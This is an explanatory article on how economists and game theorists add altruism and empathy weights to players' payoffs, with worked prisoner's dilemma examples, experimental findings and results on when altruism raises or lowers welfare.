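# Altruism and Empathy Terms in Game Payoffs

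## Material payoffs, utilities and a worked prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, an altruism or empathy term is added to a player's utility to represent concern for how another player fares. Economists and psychologists use such terms to explain why strangers in laboratory experiments regularly give up money for each other, even when they meet only once and anonymously. A player interested only in their own earnings would not do this. The simplest term multiplies the other player's payoff by a fixed number, an idea the economist Francis Edgeworth expressed as a formula in 1881. Other models use the other player's wellbeing instead of their payoff, or let the number change with how the other player behaves. The main rival explanations are inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs) and warm glow (satisfaction from the act of giving itself).

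Models of altruism and empathy all follow much the same procedure. The modeller starts with a table of the players' material payoffs, replaces each payoff with a number for how much that player values the outcome, and solves the new game using standard game theory.

### A dilemma in money

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a list of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each either cooperate or defect. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

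| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3; against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is the best reply in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and a player does not need to guess what the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is mutual defection.

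The game is a dilemma because both players would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is the only outcome here that is not Pareto efficient. Even the outcomes where one player gets 5 and the other gets 0 are efficient, because any other outcome would leave the player with 5 worse off.

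Researchers usually write the four payoffs as T for the temptation to defect (5 here), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) follows an older convention and also requires 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff. The example just meets this condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

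### What a cooperator refutes

The numbers in the table are material payoffs (π), which are what each player receives, usually in money, before any concern for others is included. Gächter and colleagues make no claim about how such payoffs relate to utility. Utility (U) ranks outcomes by how much a player values them. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Social preferences* defines it so that people choose the outcome with higher utility when both are feasible. A selfish player has U = π. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) say that a person has social preferences when their utility also depends on at least one other player's material payoff.

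The case for defection therefore implicitly assumes that a player's utility equals their own payoff. Defecting earns more money whatever the other player does, but without this assumption it does not follow that a utility maximiser will defect. Someone who understands the table and deliberately cooperates has shown that the assumption is false for them, and they may still be maximising utility.

In *Testing game theory*, the economist Jörgen Weibull (2000) criticizes the habit of claiming that laboratory subjects violate game theory. Experimenters specify the "game protocol", his term for the rules subjects face, but they mostly assume the subjects' preferences, which are also part of what defines a game. An experimenter who hands two people the table above therefore knows the protocol but not which game they are playing. Weibull argues that the data can reject only a joint hypothesis about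 preferences, rationality and knowledge. A cooperator may value the partner's earnings, but may also have misread the instructions or picked at random, so any attempt to estimate an altruism weight has to account for these other explanations.

The obvious danger in this defence is that if any choice can count as the one the player preferred, no choice can contradict the theory. Carpenter's (2008) dictionary entry, *social preferences*, recounts that economists long resisted social preferences for this reason, since with enough extra elements in the utility function, economic theory can explain everything "and, therefore, nothing". On one reading of game theory, this is not a danger, because payoffs are whatever the players' choices reveal, and by definition nobody can cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*,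 argues that payoffs cannot be tied to choices in this way. The table shows one difficulty. The row player picks a row, not a cell, and that choice reflects a guess about the column as well as a ranking of the outcomes, so the same choice can come from different preferences combined with different guesses.

A better answer to the worry is to restrict the altruism term. The term is justified if one number, fixed in advance, must generate the utilities in all four cells, and preferably in other games too, because such a model can be wrong.

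### From payoff table to transformed game

Take the simplest rule. Each player's utility is their own material payoff plus a times the other player's:

U = π(own) + a × π(other)

The number a is the altruism weight. A player with a = 0 is selfish, one with a = 1 values a unit for the other player as much as a unit for themselves, and one with a < 0 is spiteful. If both players have a = 1/2, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to each and mutual defection is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. When only one player cooperates, the cooperator has a utility of 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 and the defector has a utility of 5 + 0 = 5. Replacing the monetary payoffs with these utilities gives the transformed game.

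| Utilities at a = 1/2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The best reply to a cooperator is still to defect (5 beats 4.5), but the best reply to a defector is now to cooperate (2.5 beats 1.5). This makes the game an anti-coordination game, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. It is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium. In two of the three equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. In the third, each player cooperates with probability 2/3.

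An altruist who gives the other player's material payoff half the weight of their own should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector lowers the altruist's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, which is worth 2 to the altruist. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the altruist's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3, which is worth only 1.5.

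How altruism changes a dilemma depends on the payoffs as well as on the weight. In CORE Econ's version, two farmers, Anil and Bala, choose between a toxic pesticide and a harmless method of pest control, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here. Cooperating always lowers a farmer's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the dominant strategy switches directly from defection to cooperation once the weight exceeds one half.

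Suppose that players care nothing for each other's earnings but lose 3 units of utility whenever they defect on a cooperator. The lone defector's utility falls from 5 to 2, and the other utilities stay the same. The best reply to cooperation is now cooperation (3 beats 2), and the best reply to defection is still defection (1 beats 0). The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which the best reply is to match the other player. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

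No positive value of a can produce that pattern from the 5-3-1-0 table. A weight large enough to justify giving up 2 to give the other player 3 is more than large enough to justify giving up 1 to give them 4, so anyone who cooperates with cooperators out of this kind of altruism must also cooperate with defectors. Greater confidence that the other player will cooperate weakens the reason to cooperate in the anti-coordination game above, where a player should cooperate only if they put the chance of the other cooperating below 2/3. It strengthens the reason to cooperate in the coordination game, where that chance must be above 1/2.

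### The standard experiments and what people do in them

Most of the evidence comes from a few games besides the prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters typically have anonymous players play each game once, because players who expect to meet again or gain a reputation have selfish reasons to be generous.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to pass to a second player, who has no decision to make. A selfish dictator passes nothing. Dictators give about 20% on average, according to Fehr and Charness.

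In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer would offer the minimum. In practice, many responders reject uneven offers, and responders end up with roughly 40% of the money on average.

In the trust game, an investor sends part of an endowment to a trustee, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, typically by three. The trustee then decides how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish investor who foresees this sends nothing. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) cites a worldwide meta-analysis in which investors sent 50% of their endowment on average and trustees returned about 37% of what they received.

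The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member divides an endowment between a private account and a common one. The experimenter multiplies the common account by a factor greater than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. With four players and a factor of 1.6, a member who contributes a token gives up 1, and every member, including the contributor, receives 0.4. Contributing nothing is therefore dominant, although full contribution maximizes the group's total payoff. Bartoš and Levely note that the game reduces to a prisoner's dilemma when there are two players.

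Gächter and colleagues had 162 participants from the University of Nottingham's student pool and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, play eight one-shot prisoner's dilemmas without learning any results until the end. Another 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers played just one of the eight. Cooperation rates ranged across the games from 28% to 49% among the students, from 40% to 60% among the workers who played all eight, and from 47% to 64% among those who played one. One game paid 800, 500, 200 and 20, which is very nearly the 5-3-1-0 table multiplied by 160. Selfish players who understood the payoffs would never have cooperated in that game, but 38% of the students did, as did 40% of the workers who played all eight games and 53% of those who played only that one.

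A far larger study found a higher cooperation rate, but its game is less suited to the question. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026), a summary of a paper in *Science*, reports that 69% of more than 100,000 participants in 125 countries cooperated. Each participant chose to receive either $100 or $70, and if both members of a pair took the $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. Cooperating did not raise the partner's earnings, and two defectors earned more than two cooperators. Each participant also had little at stake, because the researchers drew one country from the 114 where payment was possible and made the decision real for a tenth of the participants there (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025, *Global Evidence on Cooperation*). The 69% rate is good evidence that most people will give up some money for a common good, but a poor measure of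 how much they value a partner's payoff.

The role of beliefs is harder to reconcile with a fixed altruism weight. Players in both of Gächter and colleagues' smaller samples were more likely to cooperate when they thought the other player would (rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.41), as people do in a coordination game. But cooperators may assume that others are like them, so the correlation does not show which causes which. In the global study, a random group of respondents were told that most people worldwide regard climate change as a serious problem, and according to the University of Bonn, both expectations and cooperation rose. However, that game is built to reward matching the other player's choice. A player who cares only about money and the donation gains by cooperating with a cooperator if they value a donated dollar at more than 7.5 cents, but never gains by cooperating with a defector.

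Findings also differ on whether people respond to the size of the benefit. Gächter and colleagues found more cooperation where mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection, as one would expect if people care about others. The University of Innsbruck's *One-time cooperation decisions unaffected by increased benefits* describes one-shot public goods games in which Natalie Struwe, Esther Blanco and James Walker raised the benefits and contributions stayed at around 40%. If people gave because they put weight on what others receive, more of them should give when a gift does more good.

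### Where the models part

A positive weight on the other player's payoff explains why dictators give, but not why responders reject offers, since they give up money to make the proposer poorer. A negative weight has the opposite problem. Fehr and Charness conclude that neither simple altruism nor simple spite explains both. So some models treat the weight as a stable trait of a person, while others let it depend on who is ahead or on how kindly the other player has behaved.

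Models also differ in what the extra term refers to. A player may care about the money the other receives or about how satisfied the other is with the whole outcome. If both players care about each other's satisfaction, each one's satisfaction depends partly on the other's, so the modeller has to solve a pair of equations before writing the transformed payoff table.

A dictator who gives away $2 out of $10 may want the recipient to have it, may dislike being so far ahead, may enjoy giving, or may think that giving something is expected. These motives can lead to different choices in other games, so an altruism weight that fits this gift exactly may still give wrong predictions for the prisoner's dilemma.

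## A fixed weight on the other player's payoff

Under the rule U = π(own) + a × π(other), a player trades the other player's earnings against their own at a constant rate. A player with a = 1/2 gives up $1 whenever this brings the other player more than $2, regardless of who is richer or how the other player has behaved. More generally, an altruist accepts a cost c to give a benefit b when a × b exceeds c. A spiteful player with a = −1/2 gives up $1 to cost the other player more than $2.

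### The case for a single number

A model with one fixed weight is easy to refute because a few choices can narrow the weight enough to predict others. Someone who gives up $1 so that another person gets $3 has a weight of at least 1/3. If they refuse to give up $2 for the same $3, their weight is at most 2/3. The model then predicts that in the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma they will cooperate with a defector but not with a cooperator. If they do the opposite, either they made a mistake or their weight is not fixed.

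The rule also applies to any game with material payoffs. With more than two players, a multiplies the sum of the other players' payoffs. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine, 2017) applies the rule to wireless devices that share a channel. If two devices transmit at once, both messages fail. Two selfish devices can get stuck in this outcome because neither gains by waiting. With any positive weight, waiting is better because it lets the other message through. The paper also reports a 47-person study of empathy and cooperation.

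Paying in cents instead of dollars, or giving everyone an extra $5 for turning up, doesn't change how a player ranks the options. This is convenient, but it requires the strong assumption that people are exactly as generous with $1,000 as with $1.

Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, points out that biologists use the same formula for kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours acts that maximise an individual's own fitness plus the fitness of each affected relative multiplied by their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. This is a reason to expect such a weight within families, but not between anonymous strangers. Milchtaich also argues that the linear rule approximates some more complicated models when altruism is weak, so its odd results may carry over to them.

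### From Edgeworth to Becker

The oldest name for the weight is the "coefficient of effective sympathy", which Milchtaich credits to Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) also dates the formula to the 1880s, in a version where the weights on the two payoffs sum to one. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) instead names a 1995 work by Ledyard as perhaps the first published suggestion of something similar.

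Gary Becker brought altruism into the economics of the family in the 1970s. Friedman's *The Economics of Altruism* describes his theory as adding one simple assumption to standard economics, but notes that it does not fit all altruistic behaviour. The theory's best-known result is the "rotten kid" theorem of 1974. Collins's *Rotten kids and altruism* gives its premise: a parent cares about all the children and gives them money, but one child is selfish and would like to harm the others. Becker concluded that the selfish child will behave well anyway, because the parent's gifts depend on what everyone has.

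Suppose the parent has $90, each of two children has $15, and the parent always shares the family's money equally, so everyone ends up with $40. The selfish child could gain $5 by doing $11 of damage to the sibling. The family's total would fall from $120 to $114, and everyone, including the selfish child, would end up with $38.

The linear rule cannot reproduce the way Becker's parent divides money between people. In the dictator game, a dictator with $10 loses 1 unit of utility and gains a units for each dollar given away, from the first to the tenth. The dictator should therefore give nothing if a is below 1 and everything if a is above 1, but many people who play the game give something in between.

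The usual fix is to assume that each extra dollar matters less the more a person has. If the dictator maximises log π(own) + a × log π(other), a weight of a = 1/4 leads to a gift of $2 out of $10. However, the weight that fits a given gift depends on which curve the modeller chooses. The linear rule avoids this problem and works best in games with a few fixed outcomes, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

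### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

Take any prisoner's dilemma with T > R > P > S. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a utility of R + aR and defecting gives T + aS. Cooperation is a best reply when

R + aR ≥ T + aS, which means a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Against a defector, cooperating gives S + aT and defecting gives P + aP. Cooperation is a best reply when

S + aT ≥ P + aP, which means a ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

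Each threshold is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff the other player gains. In the 5-3-1-0 table, the threshold is 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector. Players with a weight below 1/4 always defect, and those above 2/3 always cooperate. Two players with weights in between face an anti-coordination game, as they did at a = 1/2.

Other payoffs reverse the order of the two thresholds. A player who cooperates gives up T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector, and raises the other player's payoff by R − S and T − P respectively. If T − R is larger than P − S, then T + S is larger than R + P, so T − P is larger than R − S. Cooperating with a cooperator then means giving up more to help the other player less, so the threshold against a cooperator is higher. If P − S is larger, the threshold against a defector is higher, and players whose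 weight lies between the two thresholds cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate. If T − R and P − S are equal, the thresholds are equal too.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Game at weights in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Anti-coordination |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.625 | 0.3 | Anti-coordination |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
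| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Coordination |

The formulas also explain the older convention that 2R must exceed T + S. This condition holds exactly when the threshold against a cooperator is below 1, so someone who values the other player's money as much as their own will cooperate with a cooperator.

Powers and colleagues generalise the rule by giving each player two weights, one for each payoff, and arranging the four numbers in a matrix:

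U₁ = a₁₁π₁ + a₁₂π₂

U₂ = a₂₁π₁ + a₂₂π₂

Dividing both of a player's weights by the weight on their own payoff doesn't change any of their decisions, as long as that weight is positive. Player 1's altruism weight is then a₁₂/a₁₁, and the matrix reduces to the simple rule, except that the two players can have different weights. In the 5-3-1-0 game, a player with a weight of 0.7 who meets a selfish player will cooperate and earn nothing, because the selfish player will defect. The matrix also allows a negative weight on one's own payoff, which Powers and colleagues call self-abnegation.

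They use the prisoner's dilemma and the threshold (T − R)/(R − S) to prove that a dominated strategy, one that is never better than an alternative, can become a sensible choice under altruism. However, their summary of the outcomes omits some cases. It lists mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a mixture as the equilibria between two players with medium weights. That is true of the 4-3-2-0 table but not of the 5-3-1-0 table, where exactly one player cooperates in each equilibrium without randomisation.

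Powers and colleagues also claim that altruism reduces inequality, but they calculate the gap between utilities. If both players have weight a, the gap between their utilities is 1 − a times the gap between their payoffs, even if nobody changes their behaviour. At a = 1/2 in the 5-3-1-0 game, a lone cooperator has a utility of 2.5 and the defector has 5, but they still earn 0 and 5 in money. Selfish players would have earned 1 each, so in this case altruism increases inequality in money, which is the kind most people care about.

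In a zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, a weight below 1 does not change behaviour. The other player's payoff is the negative of one's own, so U = (1 − a) × π(own), and the best choice stays the same. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Powers and colleagues turn matching pennies into a coordination game, but only by making one player want to lose.

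### Whether altruism raises earnings

*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts 2006) shows two ways in which people who care about each other can earn less between them than if they were selfish. In one example, two students each decide whether to study for an exam. A student who studies gets 2 whatever the other does. A student who does not study gets −4 if the other studies and 0 if neither does.

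| | Study | Don't study |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| Don't study | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Selfish students both study, since studying is dominant, and this is also the best outcome for the pair. Now suppose each student has altruism weight a and expects the other not to study. Studying would raise the student's own payoff by 2 but lower the other's by 4, so the student values the change at 2 − 4a. If a is above 1/2, this is negative and the student prefers not to study. Neither student studying is then a second equilibrium, in which each gets 0 instead of 2. Even at a = 1, when both students want to maximise their total payoff, neither can improve on this outcome alone, because one student studying lowers the total from 0 to −2.

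The students could solve their coordination problem by agreeing to study. But Corts also finds that altruism can lower total welfare without such a problem, if people care about others somewhat but less than about themselves. The following table gives an example.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 8, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Down | 7, 3 | 0, 7 |

Selfish players choose Up and Left, for a total of 8. At a = 1/2, the row player prefers Down whatever the column player does. Against Left, for example, Down lowers the row player's payoff by 1 and raises the column player's by 3. Once the row player chooses Down, the column player prefers Right. That raises the column player's payoff by 4 and lowers the row player's by 7, and half of 7 is less than 4. The only equilibrium is Down and Right, with a total of 7. At a = 1, the column player would stay with Left, and the total would be 10.

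Milchtaich looks for conditions that rule out such losses in symmetric games, where all players face the same options and have the same weight. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if players who switch one after another to a nearby strategy lose by it on average. When everyone's weight rises gradually and the equilibrium shifts with it, material payoffs rise or stay the same if the equilibrium is stable throughout. If it is "definitely unstable", so that players would gain on average by switching, payoffs fall. If it is neither, payoffs can rise or fall.

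Milchtaich illustrates this with a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Production costs nothing, and the demand curve makes each firm want to produce more when its competitor does. When altruism is weak or absent, there are two symmetric equilibria, one in which each firm produces less than 2 units and one in which each produces more than 2. A small rise in altruism increases profits at the stable, low-output equilibrium but reduces them at the unstable, high-output one.

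A made-up linear example shows why. Altruism makes each firm want to produce slightly less at any given output of its competitor. Suppose a firm's best output was half its competitor's plus 1, so that both produced 2. If altruism lowers the best output by 0.1, the equilibrium falls to 1.8. Now suppose the best output was twice the competitor's minus 3, so that both produced 3. If altruism lowers it by 0.1, the only equilibrium rises to 3.1, because 2 × 3.1 − 3.1 = 3.1. The equilibrium at 3 was already unstable, since a firm would respond to any change by its competitor with a change twice as large.

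This cannot happen in a symmetric Cournot duopoly if total revenue is a concave function of total output, meaning that each extra unit adds less revenue than the one before (or reduces revenue by more). It also cannot happen if a firm always gains less from expanding when its competitor produces more. Milchtaich's demand curve violates both conditions. With that curve, firms at the high-output equilibrium would benefit from being slightly spiteful toward each other.

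The same logic applies to public goods. With a very large population and diminishing returns to contributions, more altruism leads to more of the good. With increasing returns, it leads to less of the good at an equilibrium where people contribute only part of what they have. Such an equilibrium is unstable because a small rise in contributions makes it worthwhile to contribute even more.

For symmetric games with two strategies, the test again compares R + P with T + S. In the 5-3-1-0 game, T + S is larger. As the weight rises from 1/4 to 2/3, each player cooperates with probability (4a − 1)/(1 + a) in the symmetric equilibrium, and average earnings rise steadily from 1 to 3. In the 4-3-2-0 game, R + P is larger. At weights between 1/3 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability (2 − 2a)/(1 + a), and its average earnings fall from 3 to 2 as altruism rises.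 Greater altruism makes cooperation more attractive, so players remain indifferent only if they expect less cooperation from each other. People are unlikely to stay at this equilibrium for long, because if they become even slightly more confident that the other will cooperate, cooperation becomes the better choice for both.

Milchtaich's theorem does not rule out all harm from altruism. In the exam game, the outcome in which neither student studies is stable once a exceeds 1/2. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to an existing equilibrium as it gradually moves, and two students who start out studying do keep earning 2 each. The theorem does not cover altruists who start elsewhere or jump to a new equilibrium. It also depends on the kind of stability. Altruism can make everyone worse off even at equilibria that are stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model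 in which successful strategies spread through a population.

### How much altruism a good outcome requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much concern for others is needed to make the best outcome an equilibrium. They increase each player's payoff by s times the total payoff of all players, including that player. A game's selfishness level is the smallest s at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

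In the 5-3-1-0 game, the best outcome is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6. A player who defects from it gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, to 5. The selfishness level is the gain divided by the loss, 2/1 = 2. At s = 2, cooperating is worth 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and defecting is worth 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. Since the total includes the player's own payoff, the player puts a weight of 3 on their own money and 2 on the other player's, which is an altruism weight of 2/3. This is the threshold against a cooperator derived above.

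Apt and Schäfer prove that several formulas for altruism are equivalent in this way. Readers comparing papers still have to convert the weights, because a weight of 1/2 can mean quite different things from one formula to another. The table shows the conversions for two players.

| What the player maximises | Altruism weight a when s = 1/2 | s needed for a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| own + s × total | 1/3 | 2 |
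| (1 − s) × own + s × total | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| (1 − s) × own + s × other's | 1 | 2/5 |
| (1 − s) × own + s × average | 1/3 | 4/5 |

In the linear public goods game with four players and a factor of 1.6, the selfishness level is 1, which is equivalent to an altruism weight of 1/2. Contributing a token costs the player a net 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 in total. With ten players and the same factor, the required weight rises to about 0.58. Apt and Schäfer note that experimental economists have observed more free riding in larger groups and less when the factor is higher. In the one-shot games of Struwe, Blanco and Walker, however, contributions did not respond to higher benefits.

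A low selfishness level does not guarantee a good outcome, because the definition requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. The exam game has a selfishness level of 0 because selfish students already do the best thing. Altruism can only add a worse equilibrium. The 4-3-2-0 game has a level of 1/2, compared with 2 for the 5-3-1-0 game, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the 4-3-2-0 game until a exceeds 1.

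A game can have an infinite selfishness level even when a partial weight achieves most of the possible gain. Apt and Schäfer show that Cournot competition has an infinite level, so no weight below 1 brings the firms to their joint optimum. But two firms with no costs and a price of 12 minus total output earn 16 each if selfish, about 17.6 at a = 1/2, and 18 at a = 1, so half the full weight brings about four-fifths of the possible gain.

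### The worst equilibrium

Computer scientists often measure inefficiency by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. They usually calculate the highest value of this ratio across a class of games. Chen and colleagues find that altruism often raises it. In linear congestion games, where players choose routes that become slower in proportion to the number of users, the ratio is (5 + 4a)/(2 + a) when everyone has weight a, so it rises from 2.5 for selfish players (a = 0) to 3 at a = 1. In games where n players share the cost of the facilities they use, the ratio is n/(1 − a), which grows without limit as a approaches 1. In a third class, where players choose resources and extra ones add less and less to the total benefit, the ratio is 2 for every weight.

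A cost-sharing game with two players shows how this can happen. Both use a facility that costs 4 and pay 2 each, although they could share another that costs 1. A selfish player would switch and pay 1 instead of 2, and the other would follow. For a player with a = 1/2, switching saves 1 but leaves the other player to pay 4 instead of 2. Half of that extra 2 cancels the saving, so the player has no reason to switch, and the pair can go on paying four times what they need to. As in the exam game, each player is reluctant to switch alone because it would hurt the other.

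Altruism makes players less willing to switch, which can preserve good outcomes as well as bad ones. In linear congestion games, Chen and colleagues' upper limit on the cost of the best equilibrium falls from twice the optimum for selfish players to the optimum at a = 1. The worst equilibrium also improves in some simpler games. When each player chooses one resource from the same list without randomising, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) reports earlier work in which the price of anarchy also falls as altruism increases when there are infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect on traffic. These figures describe the worst game in each class, so they give little idea of what altruism does in a typical one.

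### Altruism in games that unfold over time

A Markov game is played in rounds, and the players' actions in each round determine both their immediate rewards and the situation they face next. Under the linear rule, adding *a* times the other player's reward in every round is equivalent to adding *a* times their expected total at the end. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses logarithms instead, because maximising a simple sum can produce very unequal outcomes. Each player maximises the logarithm of their own expected total reward plus *a* times the logarithm of everyone else's, with later rewards counting for less.

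Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of the whole stream of rewards rather than of each round's reward, so two players who take turns at a privilege can count as treating each other fairly even though every round is unequal. They derive learning algorithms for this objective and test them in several simulated social dilemmas.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the logarithmic rule makes cooperation a best reply to cooperation when a, the weight on the other player's payoff, is at least (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). The formula requires positive payoffs, so it applies to the 5-3-1-0 table only after a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 1 gives a threshold of about 0.29, and adding 10 gives about 0.55. The linear threshold is 2/3 in both cases. With logarithms, a show-up fee can therefore change who should cooperate, and an experimenter has to decide whether to count the money people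 bring with them as part of their payoff.

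## Sharing the other player's utility

A player who puts a fixed weight on another player's payoff cares about what that player receives, regardless of how they feel about it. Suppose Bea wins $10 and happily gives it all to her brother. A player who puts weight on Bea's payoff has no reason to be glad, because Bea has no more money than before. But a player who empathises with Bea is glad because she is, since empathy responds to her utility, which includes her feelings about her brother.

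If two players respond to each other in this way, each utility depends on the other:

U₁ = π₁ + kU₂

U₂ = π₂ + kU₁

The number k is the utility weight. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = π₁ + kπ₂ + k²U₁. For any k between −1 and 1, this means

U₁ = (π₁ + kπ₂)/(1 − k²).

Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change anyone's decisions, so the player chooses as if they had an altruism weight of a = k. In the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma with k = 1/2, the utilities are as follows.

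| Utilities at k = 1/2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 3.33, 6.67 |
| Defect | 6.67, 3.33 | 2, 2 |

Each number is 4/3 of the corresponding number in the transformed game at a = 1/2, so the equilibria are the same. They also match when the two players' weights differ. If the weights are k₁ and k₂, player 1's utility is (π₁ + k₁π₂)/(1 − k₁k₂), so player 1 acts on a weight of k₁ on player 2's payoff whatever k₂ is, as long as k₁k₂ is below 1. Therefore, if both concerns are linear, we cannot tell from choices in two-player games whether people care about each other's payoffs or each other's utilities.

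Decision analysts have argued about whether one player's utility should include the other's. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) discusses an objection by Bell and Keeney that this counts value twice. If I enjoy a meal, my partner is pleased that I enjoyed it, and I am then pleased again because my partner is. Simon and colleagues reply that solving the equations together gives a definite answer without an endless calculation. In the two-player linear case, the double counting is harmless because it inflates the value of both payoffs by the same factor.

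### The units of someone else's utility

Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, builds a general model of this feedback in rounds. Players start with their base payoffs, meaning what each outcome would be worth to them if nobody else were involved. Each player then repeatedly recalculates their utility using the other's latest utility, and their final utilities are the limit of this process. Jamison calls the recalculation rule a "synergistic utility function" if it meets certain conditions. Utility must rise with a player's own payoff and always respond in the same direction to the other player's utility. The rule must also allow for a selfish type, give zero utility when all payoffs are zero, and make the process converge.

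In the linear version, a player's utility is w times their own payoff plus k times the other's utility. Solving the two players' equations gives the first player an altruism weight of a = k₁w₂/w₁, which depends on the partner's type. Jamison describes three types: an "economist" with w = 1 and k = 0, a "socialist" with w = 1/2 and k = 1/2, and a "Jones", who wants to keep up with the neighbours, with w = 1/3 and k = −2/3. They play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, −6 and −9, in which both thresholds for cooperation are at a = 1/3.

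| Partner of a socialist | Socialist's altruism weight a | Socialist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 1 | Cooperate |
| Socialist | 1/2 | Cooperate |
| Jones | 1/3 | Indifferent |

Jamison finds it surprising that cooperating with an economist takes less altruism than cooperating with a socialist. Jamison explains this by saying that defection hurts an economist more, since a socialist is consoled by the defector's gain. But when one socialist defects on another who cooperates, the defector's utility falls from 0 to −1, so there is no gain to console the victim. The victim's utility falls by 5 instead of 9 because a socialist counts their own losses at half their size.

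The result therefore comes from requiring the sizes of the two weights to sum to one. If every player puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff, as in the equations at the start of this section, the partner's type makes no difference. Either convention is acceptable, but the modeller has to choose how large a unit of someone else's utility is. The material model avoids this difficulty because it measures both players' payoffs in dollars. Jamison acknowledges that the model has to assume utilities are comparable between people.

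Jamison also uses a curved rule to explain why dictators give away part of their money. If the dictator's utility is the average of π(own) and the square root of the product π(own) × U(other), and the recipient is selfish, the dictator keeps $8.54 out of $10, which is close to what real dictators keep on average. However, a selfish recipient's utility equals their payoff, so the same curve applied to payoffs would explain the gift just as well.

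### Friends of friends

With three or more players, the utility model and the material model come apart. Suppose each of n players adds k times the utility of every other player to their own payoff. Summing the equations gives the group's total utility, and substituting this back gives each player's utility:

U = [(1 − (n − 2)k) × π(own) + k × (sum of the others' payoffs)] / [(1 + k)(1 − (n − 1)k)]

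The denominator is positive if k is positive and below 1/(n − 1). Dividing the weight on the others' payoffs by the weight on the player's own gives the altruism weight:

a = k/(1 − (n − 2)k)

With three players, k = 0.2 acts like an altruism weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The extra 0.05 comes from indirect concern, because a dollar that makes player 2 happier also makes player 3 happier, and player 1 cares about player 3 too. As k approaches 1/(n − 1), the altruism weight a approaches 1.

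In the linear public goods game with a factor of 1.6, the altruism weight on each other player's payoff required for cooperation rises from 1/2 among four players to about 0.58 among ten, while the corresponding weight on each other player's utility falls from 0.25 to about 0.10. A value of k fitted in one group size therefore needs to be converted before it is used for another.

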